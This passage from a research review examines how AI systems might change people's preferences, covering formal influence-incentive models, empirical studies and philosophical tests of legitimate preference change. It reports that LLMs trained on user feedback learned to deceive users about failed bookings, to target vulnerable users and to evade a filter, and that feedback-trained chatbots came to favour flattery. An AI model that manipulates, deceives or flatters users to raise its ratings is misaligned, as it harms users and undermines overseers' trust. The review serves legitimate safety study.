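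These models start from a causal diagram. If a chain of arrows leads from the system's action through people's preferences to its reward, the system may have an instrumental control incentive over those preferences, which means that changing them may be a way to get more reward. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) gives a plain-language test: if the system could choose its effect on one thing independently of its effects on everything else, would that choice matter to it?

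A path-specific objective cuts the chain. The designer picks a default action, estimates how people's preferences would develop if the system took it, and scores every other action as if preferences developed in that way:

score of *a* = reward from *a*, with preferences as they would be under the default action

If the default is that Bob stays normal, showing him conspiracy theories for H steps scores −100H instead of 100(H − 2).

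In one of their tests, an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push him into the river. An ordinary agent pushes him. An agent with a path-specific objective takes the long way, because it calculates its reward as if he were still on the path. If he ends up in the river by accident, it takes the short way. So it adapts to changes in the delicate part of the world without having any reason to cause them, unlike a system that tries to keep everything as it was. (It also has no reason to help him out of the river.)

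Their second test simulated a recommender system with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users became more interested in whatever the system showed them. Path-specific objectives slowed but didn't stop the drift in users' preferences, with little loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations caused some drift.

Farquhar and colleagues conclude that removing the incentive makes a system safe only if the delicate part of the world is also "stable", meaning that accidental effects on it are unlikely to be bad. They think this may hold for political views, which already withstand influence from many directions. But if the articles a user finds most interesting also radicalise her, a system with no incentive to radicalise her will still do so. For this reason, Carroll and colleagues define influence incentives more broadly, to include side effects.

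Beyond a single step, designers can't in general learn from experiments alone what the score would have been if the action had affected everything except people's preferences. They have to rely on a simulation or on further assumptions, which may be wrong.

### Manipulation as an unpriced effect

In economics, an externality is an effect on other people that prices don't cover, such as factory smoke. *Post-AGI Economies* (Perrier, 2026) extends the idea to influence on preferences. The paper concerns the theorem that, under certain conditions, markets can sustain any efficient distribution of goods once a government has redistributed wealth. The theorem takes people's preferences as given, but a capable AI system might change them.

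Perrier represents the formation of a person's preferences as a function Φ, which takes her history of experience and information and returns her preferences. A manipulation externality links another agent's actions to changes in Φ. It matters to the theorem if three things hold:

1. The action changes how her preferences form.
2. The change alters which of the options she can afford she would prefer to what she has.
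3. Nobody has anticipated the change, priced it, compensated for it or brought it under a system of rights.

Suppose a woman spends her money on a Spanish tutor and can afford nothing she would like better. If an app company then makes her prefer its subscription over the tutor, prices no longer keep the distribution in place. Perrier counts a change in her preferences as benign if it comes from her own learning or from public information.

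This definition improves on the other models by considering how a preference arose, not only what it is. But Perrier also counts a change as benign for the theorem if it leaves the person preferring nothing else she could afford. A streak counter that made a subscriber more attached to her existing subscription would pass, as would an influence that made people content with whatever they had. Perrier's test is whether markets can sustain a distribution, and contented people don't disturb it, so it is a poor test of whether the influence was good for them.

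### What the numbers leave out

Several of these models compare a system's policy with inaction. Carroll and colleagues use inaction to define influence, and Farquhar and colleagues need a default action. The comparison is clear for an assistant that can stay silent, but a website has to show its visitors something. In one example, Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as a recommender's default, which they admit is somewhat arbitrary. A designer who picked a different default could reach a different conclusion about the same system.

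What would happen without the system may also be bad. If Bob's friends were about to draw him into conspiracy theories, the system could not help him resist under the constrained objective, because its help would make his preferences develop differently than if it did nothing. Once most people have used AI systems since childhood, it will also be hard to say how anyone's preferences would have developed without them.

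Carroll and colleagues also assume that the designer knows every reward function a person could have and how each action would change it, which no real designer does. They argue that this strengthens their conclusion, since the difficulty remains even with full knowledge. They also add up scores over time, which some philosophers reject as a way of measuring how well a life goes. Their examples prove that each objective can fail, but don't show how often real systems would meet such cases.

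The most serious limitation appears in the second example. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone. An AI personal trainer can either nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While she is tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once she is exercising, she has more energy and scores a nudge at +100. The numbers and transitions are the same as Bob's, with exercise in place of conspiracy theories.

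Many people would want the system to leave Bob alone but might be glad if it nudged Diana. No objective that depends only on the numbers can produce both results. Under the real-time objective, the system influences both people, while under the initial objective, the constrained one and ParetoUD, it leaves both alone. Carroll and colleagues argue that if the right answers differ, the mathematics can't capture the difference. They don't claim that nudging Diana is clearly right, since she may have good reasons for wanting to rest.

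Carroll and colleagues answer the objection that the models are incomplete and that the scores should include whatever makes Bob's case different from Diana's. They say it would be very hard to get all of that information from people as scores. The evidential view gives a further reason against simply adding to the scores. The models represent a person's scores and the system's effect on them, but not what is good for her apart from those scores, so nobody can use the models to ask whether a score tracks what is good for her.

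A modeller could add that quantity and might then find that Diana would stop wanting exercise if it injured her, whereas Bob would keep wanting conspiracy theories whether or not they were true. But the modeller would have to learn this from Diana's health and from checking the theories, because the scores would look the same either way.

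## What experiments show about AI systems and human preferences

Researchers can use a mathematical model to prove that a system would gain by changing what people want, but not that any real system has done so. They have looked for evidence in simulations, experiments with paid volunteers and records of real conversations. Most of the studies that trained a system on people's reactions used simulated people, and in most of the studies that measured real people, the researchers told the system how to treat them.

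### Training a system on people's reactions

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, simulated a recommender system and 1,000 users. Each user's preference was a point on a circle, and items closer to that point engaged the user more. Preferences could drift towards whatever the recommendations made convenient. Users in some parts of the circle were also designed to choose more consistently, so a system could get more engagement by shifting users' preferences there.

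Each system's recommendations were scored against three sets of preferences: those users had at the time, those they had at the start, and those they would have developed if the recommendations had been random.

| Preferences used for scoring | System that looks one step ahead | System that plans ahead | System that plans ahead, rewarded for all three scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
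| At the start | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| After random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The ordinary system that planned ahead shifted users' preferences away from where they started and concentrated them in one region. It got the most engagement, but its recommendations had slightly negative value when judged by users' original preferences. The system that looked one step ahead shifted preferences in the same direction, but less strongly. Rewarding the planner for all three scores kept preferences much closer to where they started and reduced engagement by about 30%.

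A real company can't observe its users' preferences directly, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a model to estimate them from past choices. The model's estimates ranked the systems in the right order, but they gave the ordinary planner a score of 1.28 by users' original preferences, when the correct score was −0.08. An audit based on such estimates might identify the worse of two systems and still understate the harm.

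The simulation shows that a standard training method can find and use an influence incentive. It provides little evidence about how often this would happen, because the researchers chose conditions in which a system that planned ahead would act on the incentive.

Language models can also talk to users, which gives them more ways to affect a rating. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and gave its answers a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the model on these ratings, collected new conversations and repeated the process. They used about 128,000 opening prompts in four kinds of conversation:

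- A user tells a therapy chatbot that she badly wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rewards it for encouraging her.
- A user asks an assistant to book a trip, but the booking tool fails, which she can't see.
- A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking.
- A user asks a political question that reveals her own opinion.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The therapy chatbot encouraged drug use, and the political one agreed with extreme views. The booking assistant claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, or asked users whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. The model that gave advice about smoking left out the drawbacks, which made users more likely to try smoking.

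In the therapy and political conversations, the model only agreed with what users already wanted. The booking assistant is closer to Yudkowsky's AI, because it couldn't satisfy the user's wish and got better ratings by weakening that wish. The smoking case also involved changing what someone wanted, but the result depended on an assumption that the researchers call unrealistic. The assumption was that simulated users who tried the harmful thing had a good experience and then rated the chatbot's later answers more highly.

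The model could also learn which users to mislead. In one version of the therapy conversations, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to give those users harmful encouragement and everyone else ordinary, sensible advice. After training, it scored no worse than before on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the harm by having another model remove bad conversations from the training data. This stopped the booking assistant from lying about bookings, but the assistant learned to steer users away from booking instead. The filter caught the lie more easily than the attempt to change the user's mind.

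Companies have since described similar problems with real users' feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model trained on the "Love" reactions that people gave to messages from Meta's chatbot. Only about one message in a thousand received a "Love", so the developers built a set of a million examples in which 10% had received one.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) found that predictions of users' thumbs-up clicks agreed well with the developers' usual reward model, but that a model trained directly on them could exploit them too easily. Users seldom gave a thumbs-up to a clarifying question, even if it led to a better answer, so the signal favoured long answers over questions. They often clicked at the end of a conversation, when flattery is common, so the signal also favoured flattery. After a failed experiment, the developers used the predictions only as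 extra scores for ranking candidate answers. In its early assessment of the ChatGPT update it withdrew in April 2025, OpenAI also partly blamed a reward based on users' clicks.

These cases involve real people, but they show models exploiting habits users already had. The developers did not report measuring whether users' preferences changed.

### Changing what real people think or want

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the largest persuasion study here. The researchers ran four experiments with 6,923 people between October 2025 and May 2026. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text, typically for 14 minutes, and then rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them whether they were talking to a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an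 AI about a non-political topic.

| Human persuaders | Points of agreement they added | Extra points AI added |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after practising against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI's advantage over the practised debaters disappeared when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a debater. This cut the number of checkable claims it made per conversation from 37 to about 12. Groups of persuaders that made more claims changed people's minds more, and inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones. People were also poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with how strongly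 people felt that the persuader had lied or made things up.

This is a bigger problem for the tracking argument than the size of the effect. If false claims would have persuaded someone to support a policy just as easily, her support is weak evidence that the policy is good. But Hackenburg and colleagues didn't randomly vary how accurate the claims were, so the experiment doesn't establish that accuracy makes no difference.

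These three experiments measured stated attitudes, which reflect both beliefs about what a policy would do and preferences about the results. The fourth measured a choice by letting 2,888 people give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. Compared with a neutral chat, an AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity raised it by about 7 pence.

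Most of the change in attitudes didn't last. In September 2026 the researchers contacted participants again, and 2,782 people from the policy experiments answered, most of them about ten months after their conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, and the remaining 0.4 could be chance. The researchers also gave people from the donation experiment a new £1 bonus about four and a half months after the first. This time, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much people donated. The researchers had registered the main experiments in advance but not this follow-up, though few studies of AI influence have looked for effects so long afterwards.

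Assistants can also influence people by agreeing with them. In an experiment reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. For half of them, the researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat their behaviour as justified. Afterwards, on scales from 1 to 7, this group's ratings were about one point higher than the other group's for being in the right, and half a point lower for willingness to repair the relationship. In another experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in someone else's dispute and read an AI's reply. The effects there were larger, at about two points and one and a half points respectively.

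These figures are hard to interpret because the researchers had told the other chatbot to treat people's behaviour as unjustified, so its criticism may have produced some of the difference. They also measured only beliefs and intentions immediately after the conversation, not whether people later apologised.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, used a better comparison, a chatbot that neither agreed nor disagreed. They assigned 1,364 American adults to this neutral chatbot, an agreeable one, a challenging one, or none. Those with a chatbot had twelve conversations with it over three weeks about personal matters such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

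Every week the researchers asked people how inclined they were to seek advice from their chatbot and from those close to them. People still preferred friends and family, but by 0.37 points less on a seven-point scale if they used the agreeable chatbot rather than the neutral one. Those with the agreeable chatbot were also less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 against 5.70), although they spent about as much time with others. Both effects were small, and the researchers had chosen topics where uncritical support could do harm.

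A preference about whom to ask for advice is closer to the subject of the tracking argument than an opinion about a policy. But the study measured this preference differently before and after the conversations. The researchers first asked about AI chatbots in general, then about the particular chatbot each person had used. They also report no measurement from after people stopped using it, so the changed preference may not have lasted.

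### High ratings for misleading conversations

The experiments suggest that people often like conversations that distort their judgement, so their ratings may not correct the system. In both of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people rated the agreeable chatbot's answers about 9% higher for quality and said they were 13% more likely to use it again. They described it as objective about as often as people described the critical one that way. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three styles without labels, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the agreeable one. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say their choice gave the most useful advice.

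These ratings may accurately measure something other than the quality of the advice. Someone who has just described a quarrel with her sister may want comfort, and she may give a high score because she got it.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for distorted judgement in ordinary use of the chatbot Claude. The team, which included staff of Claude's maker, Anthropic, used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, without reading the conversations themselves. The models checked for three risks: that a user would form false beliefs, hand over her moral judgements to the chatbot, or let it make decisions that depended on her values.

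Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of false beliefs, occurred in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). Moderate or severe risks of any kind occurred in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software. The models' severity ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, which is a fairly loose standard on a four-level scale.

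The team then examined conversations that users had chosen to rate between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three risks, conversations with a moderate or severe risk received a thumbs-up more often than the average conversation. The distortion may not have caused the higher ratings, because users may have been responding to Claude's warmth or support. Users who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't.

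Most of these figures count conversations that could have distorted someone's judgement, whether or not they did. In a small number, the user's own words suggested actual harm. Some people had acted on a conspiracy theory that the chatbot confirmed, and others regretted sending messages it had written for them. The models detected signs that users had come to believe something false in 0.048% of conversations, and that they had acted against their own values in 0.018%. They detected no clear case in which a user's moral judgements no longer reflected their values.

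That last result concerns the risk closest to a changed preference, but it offers limited reassurance because Sharma and colleagues looked at each conversation separately and relied on signs such as regret. A person who has come to share the chatbot's values may not regret anything, just as users of the Spanish app don't mind that they now care about their streaks.

Some people notice flattery and dislike it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes users who stopped conversing with a chatbot for this reason and used it only for practical tasks. Their reaction may not help a developer who trains on ratings, because if these users stop having personal conversations, a larger share of the remaining ratings will come from people who enjoy the flattery.

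### Simulated users, fading effects and intentions

The obvious weakness of the training experiments is that they relied on simulated users. In the recommender study, the simulated users' preferences changed because the researchers had written a rule that changed them. Williams and colleagues answer that only a small fraction of real users would need to behave like their simulated ones, since the therapy chatbot learned to target 2% of users. The experiments on flattery make this more plausible, because many real people rate agreement highly. But those experiments didn't test whether a system trained on such ratings would change what people want. None of these studies trained a system on real people's feedback and then separately measured those people's preferences.

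The follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues suggests that changes may also fade. It is good evidence that a single conversation seldom has a large effect ten months later, which is a reason to doubt that one clever argument could permanently change what most people want. The researchers didn't test whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect, so the study is weaker evidence about an assistant that someone talks to every day.

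If developers train a system on clicks at the end of each conversation, an influence on the user that lasts only until the click can be enough to increase the system's reward. In the booking assistant's case, the user had to doubt her trip for only a minute or two.

A model that learns to influence people during training may not be trying to do so. Williams and colleagues let some of their trained models write out their reasoning before answering. The models usually justified harmful advice as good for the user. They also often wrote about manipulating the user for the user's own benefit, and in rare cases gave openly harmful reasons. This reasoning suggests intention but doesn't establish it, because a model's written reasoning may not match the process that produces its answer. In the experiments on persuasion and flattery, the researchers gave the models their aim through instructions.

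These experiments provide little evidence that any system formed its own plan to change people's preferences. That weakens predictions that depend on a system searching for new ways to change them. It doesn't make the altered preferences better evidence of what is good, because the tracking argument doesn't depend on anyone's intentions.

### What a decisive study would measure

A decisive study would train an assistant on real people's reactions and measure their preferences separately. Researchers could randomly assign volunteers to use an assistant that kept learning from their latest ratings, one trained only on preferences they had recorded at the start, or no assistant. If only the first group's preferences moved towards things that were easy for the assistant to provide, the likely cause would be its continued training on ratings that changed over time.

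The researchers would need to ask the same questions before anyone used an assistant, immediately afterwards, and again some months after everyone had stopped. Some of the questions should be real choices, such as which of two meals to receive. The lasting effect would be

(later − before, among users) − (later − before, among non-users)

Suppose 40% of people in both groups at first prefer an evening with the app to one with a neighbour. Six months later, 60% of the users do, but so do 52% of the non-users, because it is now winter. The effect is 8 points, not 20. The existing studies have some of these features but not all:

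| Study | What it measured | Same measure before exposure? | Last measurement | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, policies | Stated attitudes | Yes | 5 to 10 months later | Neutral chat with an AI |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, donations | A choice | No, only willingness to give | About 4.5 months later | Neutral chat with an AI |
| Cheng and colleagues | Beliefs and intentions | No | Immediately afterwards | Critical AI |
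| Ibrahim and colleagues, three weeks | A stated preference about advice | No, only about chatbots in general | End of the three weeks | Neutral AI |
| Ibrahim and colleagues, three styles | A choice of chatbot | No | Immediately afterwards | Neutral and challenging AI |

The researchers would also need evidence that didn't come from anyone's preferences, such as a language test for people who used the assistant to learn Spanish. Without such evidence, the study could show that the assistant had changed people but not whether it had misled them.

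The study would have to be large. In the three-week experiment, the difference in advice-seeking was 0.19 standard deviations. A simple comparison needs about 435 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size. If the effect shrank to a seventh of its size, as the AI's effect on attitudes roughly did, the comparison would need 49 times as many people, or about 21,000 in each group. Measuring preferences beforehand would reduce that to about 7,700 in each group if people's earlier and later answers had a correlation of 0.8.

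Williams and colleagues say that cost and ethics kept them from using real people, since the conversations in their study covered topics such as drug use. A study of preferences between recipes or kinds of music would avoid most of the ethical problem, and the companies that run popular assistants have enough users to carry it out.

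## Which changes of preference are legitimate

Proof that an assistant had changed what people want would not show that anything was wrong with the change. Teachers, friends and novels change people's preferences too, and most people are glad of it. Writers on AI call a change legitimate if it came about in an acceptable way, but they disagree about which ways are acceptable.

A case from the 2008 discussion of Yudkowsky's essay shows why it is hard to say which changes of preference are legitimate. A reader named Tom McCabe imagined that someone had reprogrammed everyone to like murder, so that killers wanted to kill and their victims wanted to die. What should a powerful AI then do? It could reprogram people to hate murder again. It could leave their preferences alone and forcibly stop them from killing each other, which would distress them greatly. Or it could follow their new preferences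 and create many new people so that there could be more murders.

Toby Ord described a hypothetical woman whose values change twice. At 20 she would approve of the values she will have at 40, and at 40 she would approve of those she will have at 60. But at 20 she would be appalled by her values at 60. Ord asked whether the two good changes together amount to a bad one.

According to *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, an AI system must neither cause illegitimate changes in people's preferences nor prevent legitimate ones. A system would fail this requirement if it made people like murder, or if it had kept everyone's values as they were in 1800.

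### Murder, slavery and the ancient Greeks

Yudkowsky holds that what a person should do is a fixed question, and that her responses to arguments are part of it. A change in her preferences that she reaches through arguments is therefore moral progress, whereas a hostile AI that rewires her brain harms her. This implies that an AI should judge the murders by the values people held before they were reprogrammed. Another reader pointed out that those values might or might not require the AI to reverse the reprogramming.

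Yudkowsky replied to Ord that the two changes were progress. He added that the ancient Greeks might well be horrified by some aspects of our civilisation.

This is plausible for the Greeks, but a person's approval of each step can't be enough. Suppose a woman rates the acceptability of violence at 0 out of 100, and would approve of any change of up to 10 points. Ten changes could then take her to 100, each with her approval. A patient manipulator could make everyone like murder this way. Whether the changes were progress must also depend on what caused them.

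Yudkowsky accepted changes of preference caused by learning a fact, but not those caused by being given a drug. Another reader suspected that he would still distrust an AI that persuaded him using only new facts. Yudkowsky replied that he wouldn't trust some AIs to tell him true facts, but would trust others to give him drugs. So a list of acceptable methods isn't enough either, because whether a method is safe can depend on which system uses it.

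One reader wanted the AI to reprogram everyone back, or at least to keep them from real murders, and said he would not take seriously the moral arguments of people who loved murder. McCabe replied that someone born in 1800 might have dismissed the arguments against slavery in the same way. The reader answered that if he knew anything at all about morality, he knew that murder was wrong.

He was right about murder, but a slaveholder could have been just as confident about slavery. Yudkowsky's account works well for a slaveholder who would change his mind if he heard the arguments, because his fixed question includes that response. It works less well for one who wants never to change his mind. Yudkowsky considered religious believers who insist on never changing theirs, and said that responding to factual arguments is always valid, though he conceded that this was itself a moral judgement.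 This second slaveholder would make a different judgement, so the account offers no neutral way to distinguish the end of slavery from reprogramming.

### Four tests

Suppose a slaveholder who wants never to change his mind picks up a former slave's memoir out of curiosity, and it turns him against slavery. Four tests of legitimacy give these results for him and for the people in McCabe's case:

| Test | People whom someone reprograms to like murder | The slaveholder who reads the memoir |
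|---|---|---|
| The earlier self would approve | Illegitimate | Illegitimate |
| The later self approves | Legitimate | Legitimate |
| The process was sound | Illegitimate | Legitimate |
| The change fits the person's earlier preferences about how her preferences may change | Illegitimate, if she didn't want anyone to reprogram her | Illegitimate |

Asking whether the earlier self would approve of a change protects people from a system that would benefit from changing them. But like an objective that counts only initial preferences, it entrenches whatever they happen to want at the start. The test can still allow changes that people seek. Ammann imagines Daniel, who falls asleep at a jazz concert but suspects that he is missing something. He spends several weeks listening closely and comes to love jazz. The philosopher Agnes Callard calls reasons like Daniel's "proleptic", because they rest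 on a value that he can't yet fully grasp. His change passes the test because his earlier self, who didn't yet love jazz, approved of trying to. This reasoning doesn't help with the slaveholder, who had no suspicion that he was missing anything.

One variation judges by what the person would have wanted without the AI, as the natural-shifts objective does. A researcher who proposed it in a comment on Ammann's *Risks from causing illegitimate value change* accepted that it might prevent some beneficial changes. It also gives a bad result in McCabe's case if someone other than the AI did the reprogramming, because people would still like murder without the AI.

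Approval by the later self is too easy to obtain. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that someone who could brainwash you into caring only about paperclips could probably also make you see the brainwashing as enlightenment. A stricter test would require both the earlier and later selves to approve. That would rule out the brainwashing, but the objection about the slaveholder would apply again.

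### Judging the process

Only the third test separates the slaveholder from the victims of the reprogramming. Some philosophers apply it to the whole history of a person's values. Alfred Mele imagines two equally gifted philosophers, Ann and Beth. Ann has chosen to work extremely hard. Beth has thought carefully about her life and cares more about other things, until her dean hires brainwashers who give her values just like Ann's. The two women now want the same things for the same apparent reasons, but only Ann's values seem to be her own. Mele thinks this is because the brainwashers bypassed Beth's capacity to control her own mental life. If he is right, we can't tell whether a person's preferences are legitimately hers by examining only the preferences she has now.

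John Christman holds that a preference is a person's own if she did not resist its development when she attended to it, or would not have resisted if she had attended, provided that nothing was impairing her ability to reflect. Beth's new values fail this test even if she is delighted with them, because she would have resisted the brainwashers if she had seen them at work.

Ammann proposes a similar test for AI, under which a change in preference is illegitimate if something significantly impedes the person's ability to determine the change herself and correct its course. Daniel could have stopped listening to jazz at any time. Elsa, by contrast, comes to love jazz because she joins a cult that venerates it and uses drugs and psychological pressure on its members. Finley comes to love it after a recommender system keeps suggesting videos about it. Finley's case is intermediate because nobody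 forced Finley to watch, but the system served the company's interests and may have encouraged compulsive viewing.

A change of preference can be legitimate even if the person can't stop it partway. A reader of Ammann's work compared some changes to crossing a hanging bridge, where stopping halfway is dangerous. For example, a woman who enters treatment for heroin addiction may ask the staff not to let her leave for a week, even if she begs. She gives up her power to correct the course of the change, but few people would call her recovery illegitimate.

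A sound process is also not sufficient to make a change of preference legitimate. Carlsmith imagines an altruist who learns that a certain novel would turn her into an egoist. The novel contains no falsehoods or logical errors, and she could put it down whenever she liked. It looks like brainwashing to her now, but after reading it she would say that it had shown her a better way to live. The process is much like the slaveholder's when he reads the memoir, so a test that looks only at the process can't easily approve one change and reject the other.

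One could also require a sound process to depend on what the person hears. If an orator could have persuaded his audience of anything, the preferences he gave them are suspect. The tracking argument supports this requirement, since the audience's new preferences would be the same whatever was good for them. But the novel would pass, because it works through what it says, and some ordinary attachments would fail. Carlsmith notes that people come to love their home towns and families, and would have loved different ones if they had grown up elsewhere. Young children also have little capacity for reflection to bypass, so nobody's first values can meet a standard designed for adults.

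In McCabe's case, the process test rules out both the original reprogramming and reprogramming people back. The AI could still try to persuade people to stop wanting murder, or prevent the killings by force, which restricts what people do without directly changing what they want. Ammann accepts that the test would also rule out pressing a button that instantly turned everyone against war, unless the button somehow respected each person's control over the change. Ammann thinks giving up this requirement would risk much worse outcomes.

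### Letting people set the rules

Perhaps people should decide for themselves how their preferences may change. A smoker may want to lose her desire for cigarettes, and a system that helps her do so is following her instructions. This principle would have protected people from the reprogramming if it referred to the preferences they had beforehand. If it referred to the preferences they had afterwards, it might rule out curing them, because whoever made them like murder could also have made them want never to be cured.

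Carlsmith asks why a preference about preferences should take priority. In one of his examples, Harriet feels a sadistic desire for a colleague to fail and suffer, but wishes that she didn't. Both are desires, and although it seems obvious that her wish should take priority, we may favour it only because it is kinder. Suppose instead that she felt spontaneous sympathy for the colleague and wished she were more ruthless. A system that always gave priority to such wishes would help her become more ruthless.

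People may also have conflicting or bad wishes about how they should change. The slaveholder wanted nobody to change his opinion of slavery. A system that obeyed him would have to keep the memoir from him, and the people he enslaved would suffer because his opinion stayed the same.

### What we would want if we knew more

Each of these tests relies on people as they are at a particular time, ignorance and confusion included. Idealised preferences might avoid this problem. Yudkowsky had already proposed a version of them in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), as an account of what a powerful AI should aim at. According to LessWrong's entry of the same name, the AI would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish to be, and had spent longer growing up together. It would repeat the prediction for humanity as a whole and find the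 desires that converged.

Idealising preferences has clear advantages in simple cases. Carlsmith describes Alfred, who wants his puppy to be happy but doesn't know that the puppy is an unconscious robot. If Alfred knew, he would stop caring about its happiness, so a system that served his idealised preferences would not spend his money on making the robot happy.

The proposal is also more promising in the case of slavery than requiring the approval of each slaveholder's earlier self. A slaveholder who would never have agreed to change his mind might still have changed it if he had known more. An AI that extrapolated from everyone alive in 1800 would also have included the people who were enslaved.

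But designers would still have to choose whether to idealise people's old preferences or their new ones. One of Yudkowsky's readers noticed that if the AI kept updating its calculation as people changed, it would start from the people who had been reprogrammed to like murder. If no argument could undo the reprogramming, the AI would arrange endless murders. Idealisation therefore gives better results only when the designers have chosen a good starting point.

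### Different idealisations, different answers

Carlsmith is attracted to the view that a person's idealised attitudes determine what is valuable for her. But he objects that there are many ways to idealise someone, that they may give different answers, and that nothing independent of her attitudes determines which way is right.

The order in which a person learns things can by itself change what they end up preferring. Suppose a woman is deciding whether to leave her savings to her children or to strangers in greater need, and her preference is measured on a scale from 0, wholly favouring the strangers, to 100, wholly favouring her children. She starts at 50. One argument would move her halfway from her current position to 100, and another would move her halfway to 0. She ends at 37.5 if she hears the argument for her children first, and at 62.5 if she hears it second.

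| Argument she hears first | Argument she hears last | Where she moves |
|---|---|---|
| For her children | For the strangers | 50 → 75 → 37.5 |
| For the strangers | For her children | 50 → 25 → 62.5 |

She has heard both arguments in either order, so the requirement that she know everything relevant doesn't decide between the two results. Yudkowsky suggested that an AI could consider all the possible orders together and see how similar their results were. Here both orders leave her somewhere near the middle, but favouring different sides.

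Carlsmith considers several ways of choosing an idealisation, including choosing it without consulting the person's attitudes, for instance by giving her full information. But a being that knew everything would be very unlike any human. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing off tiny machines. This being says that the patterns are a bit like happiness but probably not conscious, and that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith can't tell whether the being has discovered something precious or no longer has anything to do with what he cares about. Full information also might not settle the being's conflicts between ultimate values, if no one can work out from facts alone what to want for its own sake.

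Another way to choose an idealisation is to use the one the person favours now. This brings back the problem that preferences about preferences can conflict or be mistaken. The remaining option is to use the idealisation she would favour if she were idealised, but this is circular, like holding a vote on how to vote. She could have ten copies of herself think for a thousand years and another ten check every step, but there would always be a reason to ask for a hundred copies or a billion years.

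This is a serious objection to the constitutive view. If idealised preferences make things good for a person, no separate fact about what is good for her can settle which idealisation is correct. On the evidential view, the choice at least has a right answer, which is the idealisation whose preferences best track the good. Similarly, Carlsmith remarks that the ideal judge of the time is whoever gets the time right. We might still be unable to identify the best idealisation, but we could test candidates in cases where we already know what is good for someone.

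A defender of the constitutive view can reply that most concepts are vague. Some men are bald, even if nobody can say exactly how few hairs make a man bald. If nearly every reasonable idealisation of people as they were before the reprogramming would reject murder, the differences between idealisations don't matter in that case, though they do matter in choices like the woman's between her children and strangers. Carlsmith allows that idealisations might largely agree, but he doesn't think we can count on it. He concludes that a person has to decide for herself how much authority to give each imagined version of herself.

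### Who carries out the idealisation

A powerful AI system that works out what people would want may be able to influence the answer. Suppose it scores higher the more reliably it satisfies the woman's idealised preferences, and it can transfer her savings to her children more easily than it can find strangers in need. It can present the argument for her children last, so that her imagined self prefers giving to them, and then satisfy that preference. The system is in the same position as the boy who chose his career by choosing which parent to ask.

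Designers could make the system average over both orders, which would give exactly 50. The system would then gain nothing by choosing an order, but it might still influence what counts as an argument. When Yudkowsky suggested combining all the ways of changing someone's mind, a reader asked whether hitting her with an iron rod was one of them. Before the idealisation can begin, the designers need a test of legitimate change that excludes iron rods and includes good memoirs. Yudkowsky saw part of this problem when he wrote that a person's extrapolated values can't be defined in terms of themselves, because the definition would need some other starting point.

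The result would also be hard to check. The idealised woman exists only in the system's calculations, so nobody else can ask her whether the system has understood her. The actual woman might object to the answer, but the system could attribute her objection to ignorance. If the system instead helped her reflect over several years, she could tell people what she had come to think, but the system would also have had those years to influence her.

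It would be sensible to settle on the idealisation procedure before anyone knows which answer would be easiest to satisfy, and to have a separate system with nothing to gain carry it out. This would reduce the incentive to steer the result, but it would leave open which procedure to choose.

### Standards for a role

Some researchers want AI systems to rely less on preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that it is unclear what aligning a system with a person's preferences means once those preferences change or conflict. They propose that a system should instead follow standards appropriate to its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant. Everyone with a stake in the system would negotiate and agree on these standards. An accountant works in roughly this way. She serves her client's interests, but her professional standards forbid her to falsify his accounts, even if he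 wants her to.

In McCabe's case, an assistant with ordinary professional standards would refuse to help anyone commit murder. It would presumably also refuse to reprogram people, because rewriting a client's values is not part of an assistant's job. So it could avoid the worst of McCabe's options without deciding which preferences were really people's own.

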